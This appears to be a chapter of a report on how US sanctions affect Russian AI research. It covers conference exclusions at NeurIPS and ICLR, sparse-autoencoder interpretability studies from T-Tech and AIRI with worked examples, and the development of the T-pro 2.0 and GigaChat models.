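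### From Huawei to NeurIPS

AI researchers publish their most important work at annual conferences more than in journals. The three largest for machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and American non-profits run all three. The IEEE ran into trouble over sanctions before they did. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, and the IEEE told its editors to stop using Huawei employees as reviewers. It worried that unpublished manuscripts might contain controlled technology. The China Computer Federation, a professional society, suspended some of its cooperation with the IEEE in protest. The IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

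For the next few years the big AI conferences seem to have paid little attention to the SDN list. AIRI and Sber had 17 papers at NeurIPS in December 2024. Sber had been on the list for more than two and a half years by then, and AIRI for more than three months.

The change seems to have begun with NeurIPS 2025. A Russian researcher who posts as kefirski wrote that sanctions had affected several Russian teams since that conference, according to Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, a Chinese account of a later case. The post is weak evidence because it gives no names or numbers. NeurIPS clearly did not exclude all Russians. Yandex Research's *Papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025* lists five papers, and RTU MIREA (2025), a technical university in Moscow, announced that two of its students had contributed to a paper that received a "spotlight" distinction there. Together,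 these reports suggest that NeurIPS was excluding people by institution.

NeurIPS stated in its handbook for authors on 23 March 2026 that the foundation could not provide services, including peer review and publication, to sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to an OFAC search tool that covers several lists besides the SDN list. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, for example, appear on a list that only stops Americans from trading in their securities. A summary attached to Caixin's report mistakenly placed both companies on the SDN list.

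The China Computer Federation responded on 25 March by calling on researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientific societies, then stopped funding travel to the conference and said NeurIPS papers would no longer count as research output in its funding programmes, as Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported. Some researchers outside China protested too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore who has published on AI alignment, refused to referee for the conference that year.

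NeurIPS backed down on 27 March. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a misunderstanding between the foundation and its lawyers and said the link had covered more restrictions than the foundation had to follow. The reversal let Huawei and SMIC back in, but not organisations on the SDN list, which included about 873 Chinese entities according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026).

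NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* now bars every SDN and any person or institution that NeurIPS "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". The SDN list names the Russian institute AIRI but not its staff, yet the word "affiliated" means that a doctoral student who works there part-time can't submit a paper. The page also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

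The law may not require this much. NeurIPS counts peer review and editing as prohibited services, while OFAC decided in 2004 that journals could provide both to authors in embargoed countries. But that decision concerned countries rather than named organisations, which the NeurIPS rule covers, and a conference also registers authors and lets them present their work. OFAC can also fine people who break the rules unknowingly, so a non-profit has good reason to interpret them cautiously. NeurIPS could also ask OFAC for a licence, as GitHub did for Iran. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that the handbook could at least have said whether the organisers had tried.

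Chinese researchers had bargaining power that Russians lack, because a Chinese boycott would have removed much of the NeurIPS programme, while AIRI's absence would hardly be noticed. *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) cites an analysis showing that China overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor.

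### The paper ICLR removed

The best-documented Russian exclusion came a few weeks later, at ICLR, and involved a paper on computer-aided design (CAD), the software engineers use to draw parts and machines. In *cadrille*, Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to take a 3D scan, a set of pictures or a written description of an object and write a short program that rebuilds it as an editable design. They trained an existing vision-language model on computer-generated examples, then used reinforcement learning, rewarding designs that overlapped closely with the real object and penalising programs that failed to run. The model beat earlier systems on ten benchmarks.

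According to Machine Heart, five reviewers scored the paper 8, 8, 8, 8 and 6. On 26 January 2026, ICLR accepted it as an oral presentation, a format reserved for a small share of papers. On 18 April, less than a week before the conference opened, the programme chairs rejected it because of sanctions. This account draws on a social-media post, so the chairs' reasoning is known only second-hand.

Machine Heart also seems to name the wrong institute when it says the authors had worked at RAIRI, the AI institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. The public version of the paper gives the affiliation as "AXXX, Moscow", which looks like AIRI with three letters masked. One of the authors is Anton Konushin. In an October 2026 interview, AIRI's director, Ivan Oseledets, described another CAD system as joint work by Konushin's team, a laboratory at AIRI and Sber's AI group, according to Ведомости's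 *Иван Оселедец: Наука должна оставаться международной* (2026). AIRI is therefore more likely to be the employer. The legal position is the same either way, because the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned both institutes on the same day.

The removal also affected people outside the listed institute. The authors also gave affiliations at Moscow State University, ETH Zurich, Innopolis University and an institute in Armenia, where the corresponding author worked. Researchers in Zurich or Yerevan now have a reason to avoid collaborating with anyone from AIRI, however harmless the project.

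Some commenters suspected the researchers of hiding their affiliation. ICLR reviews papers without names or institutions, so leaving it out of the submission was normal. The masked name in the public version is stronger evidence of concealment. If researchers at sanctioned institutes begin to disguise where they work, anyone who counts publications by affiliation will underestimate what those institutes do, including their work on safety.

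### Whether safety research loses more

None of these rules singles out safety. The one excluded Russian paper whose contents are known was about computer-aided design, and the papers that got through were not about safety either. Of Yandex's five at NeurIPS 2025, one described how several copies of a language model can work in parallel on a problem, and another described a way to speed up text generation by 1.5 to 2 times. The others dealt with graph data, training sets for image generators and fast search. Yandex's conference work is mostly about efficiency. Yandex Research had 15 papers at the three big conferences in 2025, and its summary of the year's research areas doesn't mention safety.

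The *cadrille* case also shows that exclusion may do little harm to a capability team. The authors had received their five reviews before ICLR removed the paper, and the preprint and code are still public. They lost the official publication, the talk and the conversations that would have followed it. Their reinforcement learning combined two refinements that other groups had published in March 2025, and the preprint appeared in May, so the methods probably took only about two months to reach a sanctioned institute and be applied to its own model. The co-author with a post in Zurich may have helped.

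A safety team in the same position would probably lose more. The CAD researchers could see for themselves how well a design matched the object, but someone who builds a test for deceptive behaviour often needs other specialists to spot what it misses, and many of those specialists meet at these conferences. This is an inference from the nature of the work, as nobody has compared what happened to excluded safety and capability papers.

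Funding is a stronger reason to think that the rules hinder safety research more than capability research. Russian companies and the state pay for capability research, so sanctions on foreign grants barely affect it. Sber and AIRI published 440 papers in 2025, according to Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025*. Research on catastrophic risks from AI depends much more on a few philanthropic funders, most of them in the United States or Britain. Someone in Moscow who wants to do this research full-time may have no domestic employer willing to pay for it, so losing a foreign grant can end the work. The 2022 case fits this pattern, but it is a single case.

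Restrictions on advanced chips do the most damage to developers who want to train large models, whereas much interpretability research needs only a small model and a few chips. Some of that research continues inside sanctioned companies. CNews (2026) reported in October that the research laboratory of T-Technologies, the group that owns T-Bank, had developed KronSAE, a way to train sparse autoencoders with less computation. The rules on services and money, taken alone, probably slow Russian safety work more than capability work, but with chip restrictions included, the full set of sanctions may well do the reverse. Chip controls also do less to reduce the danger once a developer can download a strong model instead of training one.

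Caution extends the effect of sanctions beyond what the law forbids. Western researchers who are unsure of the rules may not answer an email from Moscow. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China, speaking of contacts with China, that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". New lists encourage this caution. In July 2026 the United States acted against 130 research and teaching institutions in Russia, China and Iran, 33 of them Russian, according to Ведомости's *Зачем США запретили 130 научных и образовательных учреждений* (2026). Yandex has nevertheless fared better than Fortune (2022) suggested when it reported in March 2022 that Russian AI researchers faced huge obstacles in working with colleagues from nearly all Western countries. The company published in 2025 with researchers at ETH Zurich and at Red Hat AI, part of an American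 software company, and had papers in the main programme of ICML in Seoul in July 2026, according to Известия's *В Южной Корее представили российские научные исследования* (2026).

The dispute with China could matter more to isolated developers than their own exclusion. On the inheritance view, much of the safety of their models comes from the foreign models they adapt, many of which are Chinese. The Chinese science association continued its boycott after NeurIPS apologised. One Chinese scientist, a former area chair at the conference, told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit papers for fear of harming their careers. If Chinese developers stop attending the meetings where people discuss safety methods, the models that Russians and Iranians download may become less safe. This effect is likely to be slow, because Chinese researchers can still read everything the conferences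 publish.

Russian scientists are looking for other places to publish. Their journal articles have shifted towards the East and the global South but have not disappeared from the West, according to Ведомости's *Как российская наука меняет географию публикаций* (2026). Oseledets denies that Russian science is isolated, but complains that sanctions often hinder its work. As an example of continuing contact, he says AIRI staff helped organise a contest at NTIRE 2026, an international image-processing event held alongside CVPR, a large American conference. AIRI is under sanctions, and other conferences were turning away its papers that same year.

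Where a venue is closed, Oseledets advises setting up a Russian one and inviting foreigners. AI Journey, an annual conference in Moscow, is already such a venue. Its accepted papers appear in a special issue of a Russian Academy of Sciences journal, according to aij.ru. It can give Russian authors reviewers and an audience, but it is a poor substitute for meeting safety specialists, many of whom live in the United States. Sber organises AI Journey, so an American who teaches a workshop there risks providing a service to an SDN.

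## Interpretability research in sanctioned Russian laboratories

Researchers in Moscow have taken up at least one branch of safety research, interpretability, despite sanctions. In 2025, teams at T-Tech, the technology arm of T-Bank, and AIRI, an institute backed by Sber, each published a study that used sparse autoencoders to examine the inner workings of language models. Everyone listed as an author gave a Russian affiliation, and much of what the teams started from is free to download, so the studies are a fair test of what isolated developers can do with publicly released materials.

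Most of the institutions involved were already on the SDN list. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* includes Skoltech, and five of the AIRI study's seven authors also belong to Skoltech. According to Free Russia Foundation's *Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology*, anyone who applies for a licence to export controlled goods to Skoltech should expect a refusal. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, lists AIRI as being on the SDN list too. AIRI's director, Ivan Oseledets, co-wrote the study.

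The Commerce Department put the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), T-Tech's partner, on the Entity List in November 2021, and the Treasury imposed heavier sanctions on it in August 2022. This probably explains why sources give different dates for the sanctions. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Sanctions Export Highlights as of August 4, 2022* (2022) puts MIPT in the same round as Skoltech, while in Skoltech's *President's address* (2022), its president told staff that MIPT had been sanctioned eight months earlier. Whether T-Tech is also blocked depends on its ownership, because T-Bank is on the SDN list and the Treasury blocks any company in which listed parties own at least half.

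### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents a token as a long list of numbers. Google's small open-weight model Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers want to identify concepts from this list, but a single number may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular mixture of all the numbers.

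An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and a sparse one has to manage this with only a few of its features active at a time. It first turns the model's activity *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *z*:

*z* = σ(*Eh* + *b*)

Here *E* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and σ is a rule that sets weak results to zero. Google's autoencoders for Gemma use a rule called JumpReLU, which keeps a strength unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise replaces it with zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activity by multiplying each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results:

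*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and *c* is another learned offset. Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss as small as possible. The AIRI team used this one:

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ‖*D*ᵢ‖

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength and the length of its direction vector, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Other designs instead cap the number of active features.

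Suppose the activity has only two numbers, *h* = (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. It can rebuild *h* exactly by using (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1) at strength 4, or by using (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the two features and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. If that feature is active mainly on texts about weddings, a researcher may label it "weddings". The researcher can steer the model towards weddings by adding a multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to the activity while the model writes.

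### Tracing features from layer to layer

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so a concept that persists through the model appears as a different feature, with a different index number, at every layer. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) from T-Tech and MIPT tried to link these features across layers. They wanted to know where each feature came from and whether the links could help with steering.

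A feature at the end of a layer can come from three places. It may already have been present at the end of the previous layer. It may come from the layer's attention block, which draws in information from other tokens, or from its MLP, a block that processes each token separately. Laptev and colleagues scored each possible source by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. For directions of length 1, it is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. If the feature has direction *f* and a source's autoencoder has directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, the source's score is its best match:

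*s* = max over *k* of (*f* · *d*ₖ)

A feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) can be compared with other features by cosine similarity. The previous layer's features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), score 0.8 and 0.6, so its best match is 0.8. The MLP's feature, (0.6, 0.8), scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the attention block's only feature, (0.6, −0.8), scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Since the previous layer and the MLP both match well, the MLP has probably processed a feature that already existed. If the previous layer had contained only (−0.6, 0.8), its score would have been 0 and the feature would count as newborn. A feature that matches only the previous layer has passed through unchanged. Cosine similarity cannot explain a feature that matches nothing.

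A high cosine score is stronger evidence of a match in a real model than between vectors of only two numbers. Random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best of 16,000 random candidates would reach only about 0.08. Laptev and colleagues traced a feature that is active on particle physics back from layer 24 of Gemma. At layer 7, its ancestor scored 0.82 against an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, and 0.30 against a previous-layer feature about detecting dark matter. The team classed the ancestor as processed, but another team might have called it newborn, because what counts as a high score varies by layer and is partly a matter of judgement.

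To check the method, the team ran Gemma on general web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, taking 250 samples of each and five tokens per sample. They grouped every active feature by which of its matched predecessors were active at the same time. The cosine scores mostly differed between groups as expected. For instance, every statistical test found different attention scores for features with an active match only in the MLP block and features with active matches in both the MLP and attention blocks. However, the largest group was "from nowhere", made up of features with no active predecessor. Origins were most uncertain in the first six layers, and fewer new features appeared after layer 18.

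Features can be active together without one causing the other, so the team also switched predecessors off. They tested 13,106 active features, taken from five tokens in each of 35 texts at layers 6, 12 and 18. They subtracted the predecessor's direction, multiplied by its strength, from the model's activity and checked whether the later feature disappeared. Removing the closest match made the later feature disappear much more often than removing one picked at random from the five closest, which is good evidence that the closest match often has a causal role. When a feature had several predecessors, the team usually had to remove all of them.

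The steering experiments used these links to intervene at many layers at once. In one, the team tried to stop Gemma from writing about physics after a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They began with ten physics features and added related ones from other layers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini graded the results from 0 to 5 for topic and for coherence. Spreading small changes over several layers worked better than intervening at a single layer, and the results depended less on the exact settings. Adding a topic was harder than removing one. Boosting features for religion could shift the output towards biblical text, but boosting many related features at once sometimes made the writing less coherent.

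Laptev and colleagues also explained why strengthening a feature for London made Gemma write about fashion, a side effect other researchers had noticed. They traced the feature back and found that its predecessors in the first half of the model concerned fashion. Anyone who uses steering for safety needs to know about such side effects, because a change meant to suppress one thing may alter another. A censor could use the same technique to keep a model off a forbidden topic, and Laptev and colleagues acknowledge that it could be used maliciously.

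### Looking for reasoning inside DeepSeek

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) on the AIRI team studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training Meta's Llama to reason. The team trained their own autoencoder on the model's layer 19, using a billion tokens of text, half ordinary chat and half reasoning by DeepSeek's larger R1 model. The autoencoder has 65,536 features to represent the layer's activity, which consists of 4,096 numbers. With about 85 features active at a time, it accounts for 84.2 per cent of the variation in that activity, which is a respectable result.

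Nobody could inspect 65,536 features by hand, so the team built a filter. They compared R1's reasoning with plain written solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that R1 used far more often, of the kind that Khamadeev and Galichin (2025), in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, illustrate with "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". They then gave each feature a score:

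ReasonScore = *p* × *H*^0.7 − *q*

Here *p* is the feature's share of all feature activity near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and *q* is its share everywhere else. *H* runs from 0, for a feature that responds to only one of the words, to 1, for a feature that responds equally to all ten. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.5 per cent of activity near the words and 0.1 per cent elsewhere. It scores 0.4 per cent if *H* is 1, but about 0.09 per cent if *H* is 0.25. The team examined the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 reflected uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

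They then steered the model with these features one at a time, adding each at twice its maximum strength. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference and eight lowered it by up to four points. The team then tested the best nine, and one that shortened the model's reasoning, on AIME 2024, a set of problems from a mathematics competition for American school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

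| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400 tokens) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

The 13.4-point gain on AIME means the model solved 20 of the 30 problems instead of 16, and it was the best result from ten features, so it is less impressive than it looks. The MATH-500 gains also overstate the improvement, because the team chose the features using that benchmark. Galichin and colleagues conclude that strengthening certain features prolongs the model's reasoning and is associated with better scores, but feature 61104 gave the best AIME result while slightly shortening the reasoning.

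In a final experiment, the team tested whether the 46 features came from DeepSeek's reasoning training. They trained an autoencoder on the original Llama and ordinary text, then continued its training with the reasoning model, the reasoning text or both. They counted a feature as present if the new autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. With ordinary text, none of the 46 appeared in either the original Llama or the reasoning model. With reasoning text, 4 per cent appeared in the original Llama. With both the reasoning model and the reasoning text, 60 or 51 per cent appeared, depending on which the team introduced first.

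These percentages are rough. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn partly different features, so a feature may be missing only because the autoencoder did not learn it. The gap between 4 and 60 per cent is still too large to dismiss.

### Whether the features track reasoning

A feature that is active whenever a model writes "wait" would pass the AIRI filter even if it had nothing to do with reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), from two University of California campuses, argues that autoencoders are prone to finding such features and gives a mathematical reason. In a simplified model, the penalty on active features reduces every strength by a fixed amount, λ/2, and sets anything at or below that amount to zero.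 Suppose λ/2 is 1 and a stretch of reasoning produces two signals, each with a total strength of 3. One is a recurring word, which has all its strength in a single direction. The other is the reasoning itself, which varies from case to case and so spreads over nine directions with strength 1 in each, for a combined strength of √9 = 3. The autoencoder keeps the word at strength 2 and loses the reasoning altogether.

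Ma and colleagues then tested real features, including some from the autoencoder AIRI had trained and released. For each model and layer, they took the 100 features that differed most between reasoning and ordinary text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the words most associated with it into ordinary text and measured how much the feature's activity rose. In the AIRI autoencoder, 77 of the 100 features responded at least weakly with mathematics problems as the reasoning text, and 46 responded strongly. With general questions, the figures were 59 and 25. Across all the models, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded.

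For features that did not respond to inserted words, the team used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. The model generated a hypothesis about what each feature detected, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased real reasoning so that it should not. The team examined 248 features this way, 40 of them from AIRI's autoencoder, and judged none to be a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down".

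This seriously weakens the AIRI interpretation but does not directly refute it, because Ma and colleagues chose their features by a different measure and did not single out AIRI's 46. However, AIRI's selection method is probably more exposed to the objection, since it looks for activity around particular words. The Californian team also applies a strict standard that requires a feature to survive any paraphrase that preserves the reasoning, and it accepts that reasoning may be spread over many features. Its own steering experiment left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, but on a different model, Gemma 3 12B.

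AIRI's best evidence that the 46 features do more than detect words is its experiment with the original Llama. If they only detected words, most of them should have appeared when that model processed the same reasoning text, but almost none did. Most likely, reasoning training created the features, but they respond mostly to a reasoning model's style of writing, so a safety team could not rely on them to tell whether a model was really checking its work.

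### A Moscow critique of the method

Some of the sharpest criticism of sparse autoencoders has come from the AIRI group itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the standard tests can distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four leading autoencoder designs on it. In the more realistic version of the data, all four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, a seemingly good result, but three had found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the best had found 43 per cent.

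The team then built deliberately weakened autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They fixed the directions at random values in one version, fixed the weights that determine when a feature is active in another, and let the directions move only a little from a random start in a third. On a standard measure of how interpretable the features are, the weakened versions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for properly trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge through its features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. An autoencoder can therefore do well on the usual tests without learning much about the model.

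The lag view holds that isolated teams can run a test but lack the judgement to know when it is too easy. The AIRI group showed that judgement about autoencoders, even though its members had published a favourable study using them and proposed a new autoencoder design in 2025. This one group's work shows that a sanctioned laboratory can do more than follow established procedures, but it does not show that Russian developers can judge a safety evaluation of a finished product.

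The criticism probably weakens the T-Tech links less than the AIRI labels. Autoencoders with random directions would not match one another at 0.82 unless they had all started from the same random values. In that case, matching features would tend to share an index number, and those in the particle-physics example do not. The feature names are less reliable than the links because T-Tech took them from Neuronpedia, a public website that describes features by the text on which they are active. Liu and Deng (2026) of Peking University point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such descriptions record where a feature appears, not what it does in the model.

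### What came from abroad

Both studies depended heavily on foreign models and tools.

| Component | T-Tech and MIPT | AIRI and Skoltech |
|---|---|---|
| Model studied | Google's Gemma 2 2B | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B |
| Autoencoders | Google's Gemma Scope; Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B; the team's own set for attention | The team's own, with training settings that Anthropic had published |
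| Descriptions of features | Neuronpedia | The team's own inspection, and OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Grading of steered text | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | Benchmark answers |

OpenAI began blocking traffic from unsupported countries, including Russia, in early July 2024, but T-Tech and AIRI must both have used its models after that. T-Tech used autoencoders that Google released at the end of that month, and AIRI studied a model from January 2025. Neither team explains how it got access, though they may have gone through a reseller or a colleague abroad. The block evidently did not stop researchers who needed a hosted model for a modest amount of grading.

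T-Tech trained its own attention autoencoders because Google's were trained at a point where the model's vectors have 2,048 numbers, and the method needs to take their cosine similarity with vectors of 2,304. The team followed Google's published recipe at a point where the sizes match. Its results showed hardly any features coming from attention, whereas Llama Scope, a second set of autoencoders the team had downloaded, showed many. Laptev and colleagues suspect that their own autoencoders "were perhaps not trained well enough", though they may be wrong, since the two underlying models differ. Still, the case resembles that of the laser builders Collins studied, who followed written instructions and built lasers that did not quite work. Llama Scope gave T-Tech a reason to doubt its own results, which the laser builders would have had to get by visiting another laboratory.

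Hardware was not a major obstacle, which fits the parity view. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. Ma and colleagues also ran their experiments on a single A100.

Work from sanctioned Russian laboratories has also reached the United States. The US Army and Navy helped fund the study by Ma and colleagues, which used an autoencoder from an institute that the US Treasury had sanctioned. AAAI, the American society that published the AIRI study, printed its affiliations in full, although NeurIPS now turns away authors from sanctioned institutions.

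The speed of adoption is harder to judge. AIRI posted the first version of its study in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek published R1. An AIRI-linked team took the same time to apply new reinforcement learning methods to computer-aided design. AIRI's study, however, applied a familiar method to a new model, and that method had taken longer to arrive. Anthropic and others introduced sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023, and members of the T-Tech team published a first study of matching features in 2024. A lag of about a year is not obviously longer than at many Western universities, and the tools that made the work easy, such as Gemma Scope, came out only at the end of July 2024.

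T-Tech's study is mainly borrowed use on the depth scale set out earlier. AIRI went further by training a good autoencoder from scratch, but on another developer's model, so its work falls just short of full reproduction.

### How much of this research there is

These studies are a tiny part of Russian AI research. Skoltech (2026) reports producing more than 300 papers at leading AI conferences from 2020 to 2026, and about 20 per cent of Russia's contribution up to 2025, which would put the national total very roughly at 1,500. AIRI reports 266 staff in 36 research groups and 91 papers at top conferences in 2024 alone. These totals cover all AI research, from computer vision to industrial applications, and do not separate out safety.

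The AIRI study of reasoning features would count as safety research if papers were classified by method, because it uses interpretability, but it might not if they were classified by purpose. It measured accuracy in mathematics and science, and its practical result was a way to make a model score higher. The T-Tech study is closer to safety because it offers a way to keep a model off a topic, although the topic in the study was physics.

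Affiliations are also inconsistent. Galichin, Oseledets and three co-authors listed AIRI as an employer in the study of reasoning features, but *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* lists the same five people under "AXXX". The computer-aided design paper that ICLR removed uses the same label. "AXXX" almost certainly means AIRI, so a search for AIRI papers would miss one of the best pieces of interpretability research to come out of Moscow.

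Money seems to be less of an obstacle for interpretability research than for research on catastrophic risk, which depends on foreign philanthropy. Galichin and colleagues thank Russia's Ministry of Economic Development for a grant. According to Skoltech (2025), the same ministry chose its AI centre for a programme that pays each winner about 301 million roubles in 2025 and 375 million in 2026, with industrial partners adding at least 30 per cent of the budget. The programme's main subjects include generative models and multi-agent systems, so interpretability researchers have to compete with capability researchers for the funding.

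The group can also train successors. Oseledets now heads a new AI faculty at Moscow State University as well as AIRI, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin's Daughter Takes Control of Closed AI Hub at Moscow State University* (2026). Students there could learn interpretability from people who have practised it, which matters if much of the skill is hard to put in writing.

### Small models and missing subjects

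The Russian studies all used models with two to eight billion parameters. These are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the findings may not carry over to stronger models. The T-Tech team steered only the smallest of the models studied and used a single prompt in its main experiment on removing a topic.

None of these studies looks for deception, tests whether a model behaves differently when its context suggests nobody is watching, or deals with the oversight of AI agents, which are also among the problems that most worry safety researchers. The studies show that researchers can be skilled with an interpretability tool without visibly applying it to these problems, but a few papers from two research groups are too little evidence to conclude that nobody in Russia works on them.

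There is no sign yet that the findings have affected a product. T-Tech builds its own language model, and one of the AIRI authors also works at Sber AI, so both groups have close ties to a company that could use the results. But all the experiments used models from Google, Meta and DeepSeek. AIRI's summary of the reasoning study discusses the method's limits and links to the code, but does not mention GigaChat. T-Bank and Sber may do such work on their own models without publishing it. A published case of either company changing or delaying a model because of autoencoder results would be the first evidence that interpretability has made a Russian system safer.

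## How Russian models are built and what safety work they report

Researchers at T-Tech and AIRI have studied the internal workings of models made by Google and DeepSeek, but T-Bank and Sber offer customers their own models. Two 2025 papers describe how the companies' engineers built such models. T-Tech adapted a Chinese model to Russian, while Sber trained one from scratch. The papers list most of the foreign methods each company adopted and include what the companies chose to report about safety.

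### T-pro 2.0, adapted from a Chinese model

T-pro 2.0 is a language model that can answer immediately or reason step by step first. It began as Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. T-Tech's Gen-T Team (2025) reports in *T-pro 2.0* that it adapted the model using a further 40 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Alibaba's total.

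The team first changed the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Qwen's tokenizer breaks Russian words into many pieces, which makes Russian answers slower and more expensive to generate. The team replaced 34,000 rarely used tokens with Cyrillic ones, cutting the average length of a Russian word on Wikipedia from 3.12 tokens to 2.38. It then trained the model on questions and answers, about half of them in Russian. A much larger Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, had rewritten the answers.

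For the next stage, the team reduced 14 million public instructions to 468,000 and added about 30,000 reasoning problems. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote several answers to each instruction, and T-Tech's reward model helped pick the best. The team then did a round of preference training. It also trained a small model that drafts a few tokens ahead for the main model to check, which makes T-pro about 1.85 times as fast.

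| Ingredient of T-pro 2.0 | Published source | Serves |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Alibaba's Qwen3-32B | Both |
| Cyrillic vocabulary | Tokenizers from Alibaba, OpenAI and two Russian projects | Capability |
| Model-written answers | Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 | Mostly capability |
| Reward model | Qwen3-32B, a 1952 statistical model of preferences and a 2025 tournament method | Both |
| Preference training | Direct preference optimisation, from Stanford | Both |
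| Faster generation | EAGLE and FR-Spec, two drafting methods | Capability |
| Toxicity and safety filtering | None named | Safety |

T-pro got most of its reasoning ability from Qwen3. On Russian translations of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, T-pro scored 70.4 per cent and the unmodified Qwen3-32B scored 70.6. The adaptation helped more with conversation. On a set of hard requests from Russian-speaking users, T-pro scored 72.6 against Qwen's 59.6, with another DeepSeek model as the judge.

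### GigaChat, trained from scratch

*GigaChat Family* (Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues, 2025) describes several of Sber's models, giving the most detail on a 20-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. It is a mixture of experts, in which most layers contain many small networks and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model therefore uses only about 3.3 billion parameters per token. Sber trained it on 9.5 trillion tokens and then extended the length of text it could handle.

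Sber's main training run took about 25 times as much computation as T-Tech's training on 40 billion tokens, by a common rule of thumb (six operations per active parameter per token). A company short of chips therefore has a reason to prefer T-Tech's approach. Sber was able to choose its model's training data, but it acknowledges in the paper that its models lacked the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1. GigaChat 2 Max, Sber's best model at the time, scored 10.2 per cent on the AIME problems in Russian in T-Tech's tests.

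Sber's weights were new, but most of the methods were not.

| Ingredient of GigaChat | Published source | Serves |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google researchers (2017), DeepSeek (2024) | Capability |
| Handling of long texts | A position-coding method that Meta researchers adapted | Capability |
| Web text and code | Common Crawl, with public filters, and StarCoder2 | Capability |
| Invented mathematics and coding problems | Methods from NuminaMath, Microsoft and Tencent | Capability |
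| Example dialogues | Sber's own annotators | Both |
| Preference training | Direct preference optimisation, which Sber modified | Both |
| Harmlessness test | A Russian version of a test from Anthropic | Safety |
| Filter on the hosted service | None named | Safety |

Sber's team also did a little interpretability research on this model. They recorded which experts the router chose for texts on different subjects and found that texts about sport, cooking, biology or programming each used a recognisable set. They then identified the experts chosen for a subject at least three times as often as they would be if use were spread evenly, and made the router favour them. Favouring the sport experts made the model write about sport, though the team warns that the method can make its writing worse. Unlike the teams at T-Tech and AIRI, Sber's team steered its own company's model, but as a demonstration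 and not to prevent harm. The team also released the code.

### Direct preference optimisation

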